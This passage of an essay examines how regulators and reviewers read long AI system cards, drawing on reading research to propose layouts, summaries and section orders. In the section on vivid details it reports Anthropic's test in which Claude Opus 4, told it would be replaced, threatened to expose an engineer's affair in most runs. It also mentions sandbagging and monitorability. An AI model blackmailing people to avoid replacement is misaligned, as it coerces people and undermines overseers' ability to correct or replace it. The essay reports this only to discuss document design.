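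However, the findings on reading time are inconsistent. In *Exploring how relevance instructions affect personal reading intentions*, 52 undergraduates read relevant information more slowly and remembered it better, although some spent more time on the irrelevant parts. *Do specific relevance instructions promote transfer appropriate processing?* also tested 52 undergraduates, who read with "what" questions, with "why" questions, or for understanding. Reading times for the targeted sentences did not differ, but students given questions did better on similar questions later. These results suggest that a checklist would help reviewers remember what it covers, but they give little reason to expect it to save time.

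### What the eyes show

Researchers can also see the effect of a reader's goal in eye movements. During reading, the eyes rest briefly on one word (a fixation) and then jump to another. *Decoding Reading Goals from Eye Movements* (2024) reports that earlier studies found that eye movements in ordinary reading differ from those in searching a text for a target word and in reading to answer a question. When people read to answer a question, the difference was most noticeable in and around the passage containing the answer.

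Hadar, Shubi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading*, asked whether a computer could infer from readers' eye movements which question they were trying to answer. They used recordings of 180 adult native English speakers reading paragraphs from Guardian articles. Participants saw a question before each paragraph and afterwards answered it from four choices, without being able to look back. The paragraphs averaged 109 words, about 32 of which contained the information needed for the answer.

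Each paragraph had three possible questions, two of which depended on the same passage and the third on a different one. The best program picked the right question 49.3% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. It was better at telling apart questions about different passages (70.9%, against about 55% by chance) than at choosing between two questions about the same passage (57.3%, against 50%). Simple methods that used only the time spent on each word did little or no better than guessing.

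Gaze shows roughly where a reader is looking for an answer, but only a little about what exactly they want to know. Nobody could use it to check whether a reviewer had understood a card. The more useful finding is that people with a question in mind can read very selectively, even within a single paragraph. The program did best with readers who spent longer on the relevant passage and less time on the surrounding text, and it also did somewhat better with those who understood the paragraph well.

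Reading selectively is risky for a reviewer because it depends on having the right question. A reviewer who asks only what Model M scored will find the complete answer on page 61 and have no reason to turn to page 139, where the tested version and its tools are described.

### Students with short texts, experts with 200 pages

Most of this research used students and short texts, and much of it studied a different task from reviewing. *Literacy Beyond Text Comprehension* notes that text-processing research before 2000 largely concerned people who were reading "to comprehend", that is, to form a memory of what the text meant, without having to decide whether it was true. *Neurocognitive Signatures of Naturalistic Reading of Scientific Texts* says that the major theories rest on analyses of narrative texts. This is slightly too broad, since Kintsch and van Dijk applied their theory to a psychological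 research report, though only to one paragraph of it.

At 300 words per page, more than 23,000 words separate page 61 of a card from page 139, over 200 times the length of the average paragraph in the eye-movement study. We can't infer from any of the experiments above how often a reader would connect two facts that far apart.

Experts do have advantages over students. Kintsch and Rawson explain that people with long practice in a field can use a "long-term working memory", which gives them quick access to knowledge related to what they are reading. An experienced physician can use it to combine a patient's data with medical knowledge and past cases and reach an intuitive diagnosis. Someone who has run many AI evaluations knows that tools can change a score, and may look for the test conditions before the result. Reviewers can also take notes, reread and search the file, none of which participants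 in the eye-movement study could do once they had moved on to the question.

But this expertise does not extend beyond the expert's own field. Current cards cover biological weapons, hacking, alignment and model welfare, and few reviewers can be expert in all of them. A virologist might see at once that the questions on page 61 were too easy but not think to ask about tools. Some regulators will also be reading these documents in English as a second language. Kimura notes in *Text Processing and Memory in EFL Reading* that many second-language readers find it hard to control their reading to suit a goal.

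Experts probably have the same difficulties as students, but less often within their own field and more often in longer documents. The laboratory percentages do not apply to them. Notes and searches help most with facts the reviewer already knows to look for, so the greatest risk is probably missing a fact like the one on page 139, which the reviewer has no particular reason to expect.

### Checking the claim on page 3

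The table shows how a careful reader would move through Model M's documents if they opened the framework right after page 3, which many readers would not do.

| After reading | The reader has to remember | What the reader can reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Page 3 | The claim is about the released Model M, and "expert threshold" needs a definition | Model M is below some level of expertise |
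| The framework | The threshold is the experts' median score | If the claim is right, Model M scored below the median |
| Page 61 | The model got 48 and the experts' median was 50 | The claim is correct |
| Page 139 | The 48 belongs to an earlier version, without tools | The claim may be correct, but this test does not establish it |

After page 61, the reader has found the definition and the evidence and compared them, which is all that most people would ask of a reviewer. The reader has still reached the wrong conclusion, and has good reason to be confident in it. A less careful reader who stopped at page 3 might have remained more open-minded.

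To correct the mistake on page 139, the reader has to recall three things from earlier: that the claim concerns the released model, that the threshold is the median, and that the score fell only two questions short. The new fact about the version makes four, which is about as much as Kintsch and Rawson think short-term memory can hold. The count is rough, since an expert might remember the definition and the score as a single item, "two short of the threshold". How much the new fact matters depends on the size of the gap. If the earlier version had answered only ten questions correctly, the released version would probably still be below the median. But it answered 48, so two more correct answers would bring the released version to the threshold, even without allowing for chance in a test of 100 questions.

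Searching the file may not help much. A reader who searches for "threshold" will find page 3 but may miss page 61, where the developer writes about a median, and page 139, where it writes about a version. A cross-reference beside the score would help, and so would naming the tested version in the claim on page 3.

The reviewer still can't say that Model M reaches the threshold. The developer has shown that an earlier version, without tools, came close to it. To settle the question, the reviewer needs the released version's score with the tools its users will have.

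## Page layout, order, headings and cross-references

Model M's developer could have prevented the reviewer's mistake by moving the one-sentence note about the earlier version from page 139 to page 61, beside the score, where readers would see both facts at once. Changes like this take a developer little work. Most of the evidence on them comes from outside AI, from students learning from short lessons and from people reading software specifications and privacy policies.

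### Cross-references and appendices

Sometimes two related facts have to appear in different places, and the developer can only add a cross-reference from one to the other. Software teams have the same problem with "use cases", which describe step by step how somebody uses a program, and the separate lists of numbered requirements that the program must meet. Karras, Risch and Klünder (2021), in *Linking Use Cases and Associated Requirements*, tracked readers' eyes to find out whether links between the two change how people read.

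Karras and colleagues gave 30 computer science students a two-page PDF. The first page had a use case about entering a lecturer in a university database, and the second had 22 requirements, nine of which applied to the use case. Ten students got no links between the pages. Another ten got an extra field in the use case that listed the numbers of all nine requirements. For the last ten, each number appeared in the use case next to the step it affected, so "User enters the data" had three requirement numbers after it. The students had up to ten minutes and could move freely between the pages. The study was first run with 15 students and then repeated with 15 more, and the table gives the combined results.

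| Links in the use case | Average moves from use case to requirements | Share of moves to a matching requirement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 | 0% |
| One list in an extra field | 2.8 | 23.7% |
| Numbers beside each step | 6.4 | 49.5% |

Only the difference between no links and numbers beside each step was statistically significant, and it was not significant in the repetition alone. The paper describes this difference as 78.1% more moves, which is too low because 6.4 is more than four times 1.4. The links did not noticeably make reading harder. The number of times the eyes came to rest, the average length of each rest and the total viewing time were similar in all three groups.

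All 30 students read the use case and then the requirements. Six of the ten who had numbers beside each step then went back and forth between the two to relate them, which was uncommon in the other groups. Karras and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the specification better as a result, so this is evidence only about where people look. They also learned little from asking the students, because the answers partly contradicted one another and the eye-tracking data.

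For a system card, the study supports putting a cross-reference in the sentence that needs it rather than in a "see also" list at the end of the chapter. Page 61 could read: "The model answered 48 of 100 questions correctly (earlier version, no tools; see page 139)." A reader who never turns to page 139 still learns the main caveats, which matters because even with the best links in the study, half the moves led somewhere else.

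Many readers will never open the appendices, so a condition that could change the verdict belongs next to the score. Question lists, long prompts and full transcripts can go in an appendix, because a reviewer needs them only to check a point in detail.

Links also go out of date. Karras and colleagues cite a case study of industrial use cases in which numbered references were very hard to maintain and easily became wrong. Developers correct system cards after publication, so page numbers are a poor target for links. A permanent identifier for each test would be safer, especially if the developer kept the same one from card to card.

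### Results beside their explanation

When a chart is on one page and its explanation on another, readers have to remember one while they look for the other. Psychologists call the resulting loss in learning the split-attention effect. Schroeder and Cenkci's *Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (2018) defines the corresponding spatial contiguity principle as the finding that people learn more when related words and pictures are near each other.

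In a 2006 meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others), Ginns found that putting words and pictures together improved learning by 0.78 standard deviations when the material was complex. Researchers usually count 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When the material was simple, the benefit was 0.28 and not statistically significant. A safety result that depends on a version, a threshold and a set of tools is complex in this sense, because readers have to consider the parts together.

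The split-attention principle looks less secure than it did in 2006. *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence...* (Zhang, 2024) lists several recent failures to find the effect. One was the third experiment in *The cognitive basis for the split-attention effect* (Pouw and colleagues, 2019), which used more realistic learning materials to test whether distance itself causes the problem. The usual explanation, that separated material overloads working memory, is also in doubt. *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle* (Schroeder and Cenkci, 2020) accepts that the principle has support but says the reason for it is unclear. Zhang notes that most studies that measured the load on readers did not find the expected difference.

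These doubts matter less for system cards, because the experiments compared layouts in which readers could easily find both halves. In a card, the two halves may be in different chapters, and the main danger is that the reader never sees one of them.

Whether to use a table or prose depends on what the developer has to convey. Tables are good for presenting the same kinds of facts about several tests, because the reader can compare them down a column.

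| Test | Version | Tools | Model score | Experts' median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert questions | Earlier | None | 48% | 50% |
| Expert questions | Released | Available | Not run | 50% |

The second row is the useful one because a table with a row for each version leaves a gap where a test wasn't run, and the developer has to fill or explain it. Someone writing a paragraph about a test has no particular reason to mention one that nobody ran. This argument is based on the reviewer's task, not on an experimental result.

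The paragraph that interprets a table should come directly below it, on the same page if possible, because table cells have too little room to explain a result. For Anthropic's influence-campaign test of Mythos 5.1, a table could hold only the word "inconclusive", and a reviewer would learn almost nothing from that without the reasons for it.

### Headings, previews and folded sections

Headings, bold type, previews and arrows show readers what a passage is for and where to find it again. Psychologists call this signalling. According to an Australian Catholic University guide for teachers, a 2018 meta-analysis by Schneider and colleagues found that signals improved memory for the material (effect size 0.53) and the ability to apply it to something new (0.33). Alpizar, Adesope and Wong found an overall effect size of 0.38 in *A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments*.

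Those effects are respectable, but they were measured on teaching materials such as videos, diagrams and slides, so the numbers do not transfer to a 200-page report. The benefit also depends on what the reader already knows. *Signaling text-picture relations in multimedia learning* (Richter, Scheiter and Eitel, 2016) pooled studies with 2,464 participants and found that signals linking text to pictures mainly helped people who knew little about the subject. A virologist reviewing a model card may gain little from such signals in the chapter on biological weapons, but more in the chapter on hacking.

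A heading can name a topic or state a fact. A reviewer scanning the contents list would learn nothing about the note on page 139 from the heading "Evaluation details", but would probably notice "Expert questions: earlier version, no tools". However, the developer chooses what to emphasize, and readers who are told what is relevant tend to remember less of the rest. A card with its reassuring results in bold could therefore make the worrying ones harder to recall. Giving every test a heading in the same form, including the version and conditions, would reduce this risk.

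Xiao, Wu and Jo (2026), in *Designing for Understanding*, tested previews on privacy policies, which most people skip. They combined the policies of four social networks into one text of about 2,000 words and made three web pages from it. "Plain" was continuous text with bold headings. "Tab" hid each section under its title until the reader clicked. "Highlight" also hid the sections, but showed a one-sentence summary of each. The researchers told participants, mostly university students, that they were trying out a new social network. They went through a mock sign-up, saw one version of the policy, did a short unrelated task and then answered questions. The researchers had usable data from 48 people.

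The results on reading time are confusing because Tab was quickest on average, but Highlight was quickest in rank-based tests. The average viewing time was 8.0 seconds for Plain, 6.2 for Highlight and 5.9 for Tab. Xiao and colleagues also used rank-based tests, which compare the order of the times and so give less weight to a few very slow readers. They report that on these tests people spent significantly less time on Highlight than on either Plain or Tab, and that Plain and Tab did not differ significantly.

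A few very long reading times can make averages and ranks disagree, but here they make the disagreement harder to explain. The standard deviation for Tab was 16.3 seconds, nearly three times its average, against 8.6 seconds for Highlight. A few very long times must have pulled up the Tab average, so most Tab times were probably well below it. Highlight readers also skipped fewer sections, which should have put them higher in the ranking. The paper may report the rank results in the wrong direction, but its published figures aren't enough to tell. The layouts probably did affect how long people looked, but their order is uncertain.

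The times also seem to be for single sections. The paper reports a correlation of −0.10 as statistically significant, which is impossible with 48 people but possible if the researchers counted each person's nine sections separately. If they did, the differences would look more certain than they are, because nine readings by one person are not independent. People would also have spent at most about eight seconds on an average section of about 220 words, which takes nearly a minute to read properly.

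The layout made no significant difference to how well participants understood the text. Overall, they answered 63% of the questions correctly. Scores varied far more by question than by layout, from 87.5% on personalised advertising to 27.1% on two-factor authentication. Participants who looked at the text for longer did better (a correlation of 0.33), though an interest in privacy could explain both.

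Participants rated Tab the most satisfying (7.25, against 5.35 for Highlight and 5.12 for Plain), even though Tab readers jumped around the most and often skipped sections. Highlight scored below Plain for stimulation and sense of control in Xiao and colleagues' table, although they write that Plain received the lowest ratings throughout. All three groups rated their own carefulness at about 5 out of 10.

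Asking readers which page they liked would lead a developer to choose Tab, but it wouldn't show which page they understood. Reviewers have more reason to read carefully than someone signing up for an app, so they may skip less. Even so, hiding text behind a click is a bad choice for reviewers, whose job includes noticing what they did not expect. One-sentence previews above sections that stay open seem better, provided the previews name the test and its conditions as well as the verdict.

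### Vivid details and the blackmail test

Readers can also lose the main point because something else on the page is more interesting. Psychologists call interesting but irrelevant material "seductive details". Washington State University's *Seductive details inhibit learning* (2020) describes a meta-analysis of 58 studies with more than 7,500 students, in which those whose lessons included such details learned less. A vivid idea may displace something students need from working memory, or become the theme around which they organise the rest.

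Estimates of the damage vary. ACU's *Seductive details* describes the effect in that meta-analysis as small to moderate. *Seductive Details, Cognitive Load, and Academic Achievements* (2026) pooled 177 results from 50 studies and found an average loss of 0.16 standard deviations, with the strongest effect on comprehension. That loss would move an average reader from the 50th percentile to about the 44th. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* ranks removing these details among the most effective changes to a lesson, but it covers only studies that Mayer, a leading researcher in the field, co-authored. Sundararajan, who led the 2020 meta-analysis, told the blog Learning & the Brain that the effect is "fairly small" (*Seductive details*).

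System cards contain plenty of vivid material, and the best-known example is in Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. It also gave the model emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did so in 84% of runs even when, according to the emails, its replacement shared its values and was more capable.

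Anthropic also wrote in the card that such extreme actions were "rare and difficult to elicit", although more common than in earlier models. This is compatible with the 84% figure, which comes from one scenario built to provoke the behaviour, because "rare" describes the model's behaviour more widely. But the affair and the threat are much easier to remember than the instruction about goals or the comparison with earlier models. A reader who remembers only "84%" and "blackmail" will greatly overestimate how often the model does this.

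A strong objection is that seductive details are irrelevant by definition, while the blackmail test is plainly relevant to whether the model can be trusted. Reviewers need to know if, under any realistic conditions, a model will threaten a person to avoid being replaced, and an average over thousands of ordinary conversations could hide this. A dull account of the test might get less attention than the test deserves.

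The reply is right about the test but not about every detail in it. One way to tell which details matter is to ask whether a reviewer would judge the risk differently without them. Some reviewers would without the blackmail result, but the affair could be replaced by any other damaging secret. Which details matter also depends on the reviewer's question. The Opus 4 card describes conversations between two copies of the model that drifted into spiritual language and, in one transcript, into a poem full of spiral symbols. These conversations are useful evidence to someone studying model welfare but would distract someone assessing weapons risk.

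Moving a vivid detail elsewhere may not help. QIC-WD's *Seductive Details in Training*, a guide for trainers of child welfare workers, reports that such details did the same harm at the beginning, middle or end, and whether they were near the main content or far from it. Writers would do better to keep the result and attach its conditions, so that nobody can quote one without seeing the other. For example: "In a fictional office, with instructions to consider its long-term goals and evidence of an engineer's affair, the model attempted blackmail in 84% of runs." In the next sentence, the writer should say how often the behaviour appeared elsewhere and how earlier models behaved.

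### Paper, PDF and web page

*Don't throw away your printed books* (Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, 2018) pooled 54 studies, with 171,055 participants in total, in which people read comparable texts on paper and on screens. Readers understood less on screens, by 0.21 standard deviations. The difference was 0.26 when readers had a time limit. When they set their own pace, it was 0.09, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The disadvantage of screens appeared with informational texts but not with stories.

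Reviewers are in the worst position on both counts, because they read technical documents to a deadline. But Delgado and colleagues counted any text over 1,000 words as long, included only three comparisons involving graduates or professionals, and left out texts with hyperlinks, which reviewers use all the time.

Later work mostly supports the finding but gives less cause for concern. *Reading from paper compared to screens* (Clinton, 2019) found the same disadvantage for explanatory texts and no reliable difference in reading time. It also found that people judged their own understanding more accurately on paper, which matters to a reviewer deciding whether to recheck something. *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper* (Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues, 2023) found a disadvantage of only about 0.1 for tablets and other handheld devices. Some individual studies found none,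 including *An investigation of the effects of different text formats* (2025), which tested children aged 11 and 12.

The design of a digital text may matter more than whether people read it on a screen. Clinton-Lisell, Seipel and Gilpin (2021), in *Interactive features of E-texts' effects on learning*, found that interactive features improved reading performance with an effect size of 0.66, three times the screen disadvantage that Delgado and colleagues measured. The successful studies combined several features, such as glossaries and questions with feedback, so we can't attribute the improvement to any one of them. *Digital versus Paper Reading* (2023) describes an experiment in which students scored higher on vocabulary when an online program explained the words. Students using paper or a PDF could also look the words up, but few did.

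A web version of a system card could therefore show the definition of "CB-2" or "helpful-only" when the reader points at the term. It should probably define only the terms that a verdict depends on this way. In *Scrolling and hyperlinks*, a study of schoolchildren, links that explained individual words interfered with comprehension, but scrolling did not.

PDFs have a different advantage for reviewers, because each file is a fixed version that people can save, date and cite by page. A developer can change a web page without anyone noticing, which is a serious drawback when a one-word edit could turn "low" risk into "very low" risk. Developers would not have to choose if they published both formats, with the same section numbers and a dated copy of every version. Reviewers could also mix formats, for example by printing the 31-page chapter on catastrophic risks in Anthropic's September card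 for close reading and searching the rest on screen. Tech & Learning's *The Screen Inferiority Effect* quotes Salmerón giving teachers similar advice, to use tablets for internet research and paper for understanding long texts.

### A section order for reviewers

Readers mostly follow the order of a document. The students in the linking study all read the first page before the second, and Karras and colleagues expect they would have read the requirements first if those had been on page one. In the study by Xiao and colleagues, readers of the plain privacy policy generally went from top to bottom, and their attention often declined towards the end. Many reviewers of Anthropic's September card will therefore reach its discussion of sandbagging late, after they have already judged the weapons results.

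The hardest choice is whether to put the verdict first. An early verdict favours the developer because it influences how reviewers read the evidence, but reviewers who don't know the claim can't tell which evidence to look for. A reasonable compromise is to begin with the claim and the score that would have led to the opposite verdict, so that reviewers know what evidence could prove the developer wrong.

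The table gives a proposed order on that basis. "Borrowed" means research on other kinds of reading supports the choice, and "untested" means the choice rests on reasoning about the reviewer's task. No row is labelled "tested on AI documents". The studies of model documentation by Liao, Kawakami and their colleagues, and by Hugging Face, did not compare layouts.

| Place | Content | Reason | Status |
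|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each safety claim, with the model version, the date and the score that would have changed the verdict | Reviewers need the claim before they can look for evidence | Borrowed: reading with a question |
| 2 | Changes since the last card, including dropped tests and reworded thresholds | Newcomers can't find these by themselves | Untested |
| 3 | Versions, tools and safeguards in the tests, and any signs of sandbagging | These affect how far to trust every later score | Untested |
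| 4 | One chapter per risk, with the threshold, a table of results, their interpretation and outside testers' findings under their own names | Facts that belong together stay close together | Borrowed: split attention |
| 5 | Tests the developer did not run and material it withheld | Nothing else on the page marks an absence | Untested |
| 6 | General capabilities and model welfare | Other readers need these more than risk reviewers do | Borrowed: attention declines in long texts |
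| 7 | Appendix of prompts, question lists and transcripts | Reviewers need these only for detailed checks | Borrowed: linking study |

The third place is the weakest part of this plan. Reviewers would learn the test conditions early and then have to remember them through several long chapters, the reverse of the problem with Model M. The developer should repeat the version and tools beside each score. The developer may later correct one copy and overlook the other, but producing both from a single record of the test would prevent that.

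## Short summaries, full reports and interactive cards

Even a well-ordered 200-page card takes a long time to review, and many readers will read only its summary. A good summary lets a reviewer learn in a minute or two what the developer claims and where to find the evidence. If a summary omits a result that would have changed the reviewer's mind, a reader who stops there has no way of knowing.

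### A one-page card against a report

Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) compared a short AI document with a longer one in *Impact Assessment Card*. An impact assessment covers the likely benefits and harms of one use of AI, such as face recognition at a supermarket checkout. Their card fits this on a single page. The top gives the system's name, purpose and risk level under the EU's AI Act. The middle lists the benefits, then a table of risks and the measures against them, then the data and models the system uses. The bottom shows how to report a problem, who is responsible and what certificates the system has. A QR code links to the full report.

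The researchers developed the design with 12 people in three focus groups, then tested it online with 235 people in the United States. These were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the population by age, sex and race. The report covered the same content as the card at greater length. Each person read a card about one system and a report about another, and wrote an email of 50 to 250 words after each. The two systems were the face-recognition checkout and a car park camera that reads licence plates. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee to recommend the system or advise against it. Members of the public wrote to the company running the system to thank it or ask it to remove the system.

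Two of the researchers rated every email from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). Participants rated each document's usability on a standard questionnaire scored out of 100. Each pair of figures in the table gives the group's average with the report, then with the card.

| Group | Email quality | Arguments per email | Time to read and write | Usability | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17, 3.53 | 2.61, 3.53 | 7 min 40 s, 6 min 5 s | 59, 67 | 58% |
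| Compliance experts | 2.31, 3.59 | 2.95, 3.26 | 9 min 55 s, 7 min 24 s | 58, 69 | 58% |
| Members of the public | 1.91, 2.92 | 1.57, 2.34 | 6 min 34 s, 5 min 26 s | 49, 63 | 70% |

The card did better in every column. Compliance experts, the group most like the reviewers in earlier sections, saved the most time, about a quarter. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI did not write significantly better emails than people who didn't. But the professionals were less enthusiastic about the card than the public was, and 42% of developers and compliance experts would rather have used the report. One compliance expert preferred the report because its greater detail allowed a thorough analysis.

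### What the email ratings measure

Each person in this study used both kinds of document, so differences between people can't explain the result. The raters did not know which document each email was based on, and they agreed 85% of the time. But both raters were co-authors of the paper that introduced the card, and they settled their disagreements in meetings with the rest of the team.

The rating scale is a bigger problem. To earn a 3, an email had to mention at least two risks and at least two measures to reduce them. A 4 required more than two of each. The card sets out risks and measures side by side in a table under its own heading, so a participant could score well by rewriting a few rows as sentences. With the report, the same person first had to find them in the text. The scores therefore partly reflect how easy the risks and measures were to find.

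The compliance experts' results fit this explanation. Their emails improved by 1.28 points, but the number of arguments rose only from 2.95 to 3.26, which is little compared with the spread between individuals. The card may have led them to the kinds of points that scored well, or helped them write more clearly, which also raised scores. An ethics committee would probably welcome either improvement, so the card has a real advantage, but only for writing a certain kind of email.

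The scale didn't measure whether the email was accurate. Both systems were hypothetical, participants were free to recommend or reject them, and nobody had to find a flaw. The study therefore can't show whether card readers made better decisions or would have noticed a missing test. One developer was uneasy about how simple the card was: "I can't help but think there may be something missing in the big picture." A better experiment would deliberately omit some information and count how many readers noticed.

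The report can't have been very long, either, because compliance experts took under ten minutes on average to read it and write their email. The comparison was therefore between one page and something like a few pages. Bogucka and colleagues acknowledge that cards can't replace detailed reports when someone needs comprehensive evidence for a compliance claim, as a reviewer at the AI Office usually does.

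### Short cards, long cards and trust

In an earlier study, Bracamonte and colleagues (2023) showed shorter and longer versions of a model card to people without expertise in AI. According to Bogucka and colleagues, readers found the longer versions harder to understand, but the short version made the AI seem slightly less trustworthy.

The first result concerns only how clear readers found the card. The second has two possible explanations. The short card may have left reasonable questions open, in which case lower trust was justified. Or readers may take length as a sign of diligence, whatever the pages contain. That would be a problem today, because a 300-page system card could reassure people who have read only its summary, even though its length doesn't show whether the model is safe.

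### Interactive cards

Another solution to the length problem is an interactive card, which stays complete but lets readers call up only the parts they want. Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) explored this idea with 30 people in *Interactive Model Cards*. They first interviewed ten experts in machine learning, language processing and AI ethics, using slide mock-ups. They then built a working prototype and tested it with analysts who use such models at work but have no formal training in them.

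The example was a small model that labels sentences as positive or negative. A standard card reports the model's accuracy for whichever groups of sentences the developer chose. In the interactive design, readers could type in their own sentences, upload their own data, or define a new group of examples and see how the model did on it. The developer therefore no longer decides alone which results a reviewer sees. Crisan and colleagues wanted to encourage what they call "productive skepticism", in which readers can test their trust in a model before they rely on it.

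One of the experts thought that people without training in machine learning don't know what to look for or ask. Another wanted the card to suggest groups worth examining. A third found it hard to tell which parts of the page were interactive. So an interactive card still needs a good default view for readers who never click anything.

This early evidence comes from what people said while they explored designs for a very small model. Crisan and colleagues did not measure whether interactivity led anyone to a correct conclusion. Parts of the interactive design would also be unsafe to copy, since a developer can't let the public question a version of a frontier model that lacks safeguards against helping with weapons. But developers could make the results searchable. If a reviewer of Model M could filter the tests to show only those run on the released version, the expert questions would disappear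 from the list. The reviewer would then learn in seconds that those questions were not run on the released version, instead of having to find this on page 139 of the card.

### Drug facts boxes

Medicine has better trials of short summaries, partly because researchers could ask questions with correct answers. In the United States, drug companies advertise prescription drugs to the public, and a printed advertisement comes with a dense "brief summary" of the risks. Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch of Dartmouth Medical School thought the main fault of these advertisements was that they gave no data on how well the drugs work, according to Dartmouth Medicine, the school's magazine.

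A "drug facts box" is a one-page table that gives the benefits and harms of a drug in numbers. WNYC's *How Well Does A Drug Work?* describes the box for the sleeping pill Lunesta, which has one column for people who took the drug and one for people who took a sugar pill. People on the drug fell asleep in 30 minutes, compared with 45 for those on the sugar pill, and slept 37 minutes longer. Readers can decide whether that is worth the side effects.

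Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch tested the box in two randomized trials published in 2009. In one, 231 adults aged 35 to 70 saw advertisements for two heartburn drugs, with either the facts box or the usual brief summary, according to HealthDay's *Ads Featuring 'Drug Facts Box' Help Educate Consumers*. When asked which drug they would take for bothersome heartburn, 68% of those with the box chose the objectively better one. One of the box's designers described this to WNYC as a dramatic improvement. In the other trial, of two cardiovascular drugs, readers of the box were better informed about the benefits.

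One objection is that the two groups did not have the same information. If ordinary advertisements contain no data on benefits, the box may have done better because of its content, and plain paragraphs with the same numbers might have worked as well. *Risk communication in tables versus text* makes this criticism of most studies of facts boxes. In one such study, the comparison text was a set of official drug leaflets that were long and hard to understand and lacked the box's figures on benefits and harms. *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension* adds that a guideline on health information made no clear recommendation about the boxes because only two small trials were usable, although both favoured them.

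The choice of facts in a summary may matter more than the table that presents them. *Public Understanding of Risk and Benefit of Mifepristone* supports this with a trial that compared three texts about the abortion drug: one from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), one from a vendor, and one that concentrated on the facts critical to deciding whether and how to use it. The 311 women in the trial found the FDA's text and the decision-focused text equally readable (4.21 and 4.25). But those who read the decision-focused text scored 6.34 for comprehension, against 5.40 for those who read the FDA's, a difference of about one standard deviation. The researchers would not have found this difference if they had asked only about readability.

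Who writes the summary matters too, and AI developers write their own. Woloshin and Schwartz used FDA data for the Lunesta box and had no drug to sell. *Navigating the Prescription Drug Information System*, a review that Woloshin co-wrote, reproduces a box for the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. According to the box, the two main trials, analysed together, found no meaningful difference from a placebo in memory, reasoning or functioning. The box also gives figures for brain swelling and bleeding. The manufacturer would be unlikely to choose those facts for its own one-page summary.

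### Summary tables for professionals

Most users of drug facts boxes are patients. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical research, has a problem more like an AI developer's, because its readers are largely professionals and its reviews are long. Many of its reviews now include a summary-of-findings table, which lists the main outcomes, the size of each effect and how much confidence the evidence deserves.

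*Summary of Findings tables in Cochrane reviews improved understanding and rapid retrieval* (Rosenbaum, Glenton and Oxman, 2010) reports two randomized trials of the tables. In the first, workshop participants received a review with or without the table. Of the 47 with it, 68% agreed that the main results were easy to find, compared with 40% of the 25 without it. The second trial had 33 participants at a Cochrane meeting. On two questions about the results, 93% and 87% of those with the table answered correctly, compared with 44% and 11% of those without it. Finding key information took an average of 90 seconds with the table and four minutes without it.

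Those differences are very large, but the groups were very small. The percentages don't quite fit the group sizes of 18 and 15 that Rosenbaum and colleagues give, since 93% of 18 is not a whole number. Some participants may have skipped questions, or the sizes may be swapped in the abstract. Neither would change the overall result.

The benefit varied by question. *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*, a later review, gives more detail on the second trial. The table cut the time people needed to find the risk in the control group from 4 minutes to 1.5. It did not help them find how confident the review's authors were in the evidence, which took 2.1 minutes with the table and 1.5 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. More people with the table identified the important outcomes (53%, against 33%), but this could also be chance. The clearest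 gain was therefore in looking up numbers in the table. A reviewer of a safety claim also has to look up numbers, but spends more effort deciding how far to trust them.

Even a simple table can confuse people. When Rosenbaum, Glenton and colleagues (2010) tested drafts on users in *User Testing and Stakeholder Feedback*, the main difficulty was that readers did not know what the different numbers referred to. The working group then spent most of its effort on the conflict between making the table precise and making it simple. Readers of an AI summary likewise need to know whether "48%" is the share of questions the model answered correctly, the share of attempts that succeeded, or the share of human experts the model beat.

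*Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* (Carrasco-Labra, Brignardello-Petersen and colleagues, 2015) describes a randomized trial of a redesigned table among users of Cochrane reviews. Participants rated the information in the new version as more accessible in six of seven areas, according to *The effectiveness and acceptability of evidence synthesis summary formats*. Given the mifepristone trial, these ratings seem like a reason to test the new table further, using questions that have right answers.

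These results probably carry over to finding facts in AI documents, but they carry over less well to judging those facts. Cochrane reviews mostly summarise trials of treatments that other people developed, and they use a standard scale for confidence. An AI developer summarises its own tests of its own product and has no agreed scale.

### How layered documents work and fail

A layered document has a short top level that leads to fuller levels beneath it. Bogucka's card is one such top level, with a QR code that opens the full report. For Model M, the top level could have one sentence for each safety claim, such as "An earlier version of Model M, without tools, scored just below the expert threshold; we have not tested the released version." The middle level would have a page for each claim, with the definition of the threshold, the score, the test conditions and any conflicting results.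 The bottom level would have the full method, prompts and transcripts. A journalist may need only the top level and an auditor all three, but both would read the same summary first.

A layered report works only if each level accurately represents the one below it. One risk is that the developer will be tempted to fill the summary with good news. If a card reports 60 tests and the summary mentions only the five on which the model improved most, the summary can mislead readers even if every sentence in it is true.

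Caveats also tend to disappear when writers condense a full report into a summary. Even an honest writer who has to shorten "48 of 100 questions, with an earlier version and no tools" to fit a word limit will probably cut the conditions at the end, because the rest still makes sense without them.

Some readers never read past the summary. According to RESOLV, a clear and confident summary makes them feel that they don't need to. Readers of the most readable summaries may therefore be the least likely to check anything, so the main caveat has to be in the summary itself.

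### OpenAI's overview of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published both a short summary and a full report when it released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. Its *Safety overview* (2026) covers "the most important things to know" in seven numbered points and about 800 words. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the same seven points and contains the evidence for them.

The overview includes bad news. OpenAI discloses in the first point that Astra has reached OpenAI's highest level of concern for hacking ability, and in the fifth that Astra is harder to monitor than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But the words "significant" and "significantly" appear ten times in the seven points, while only the third point contains test figures and only the third and fifth link to the evidence.

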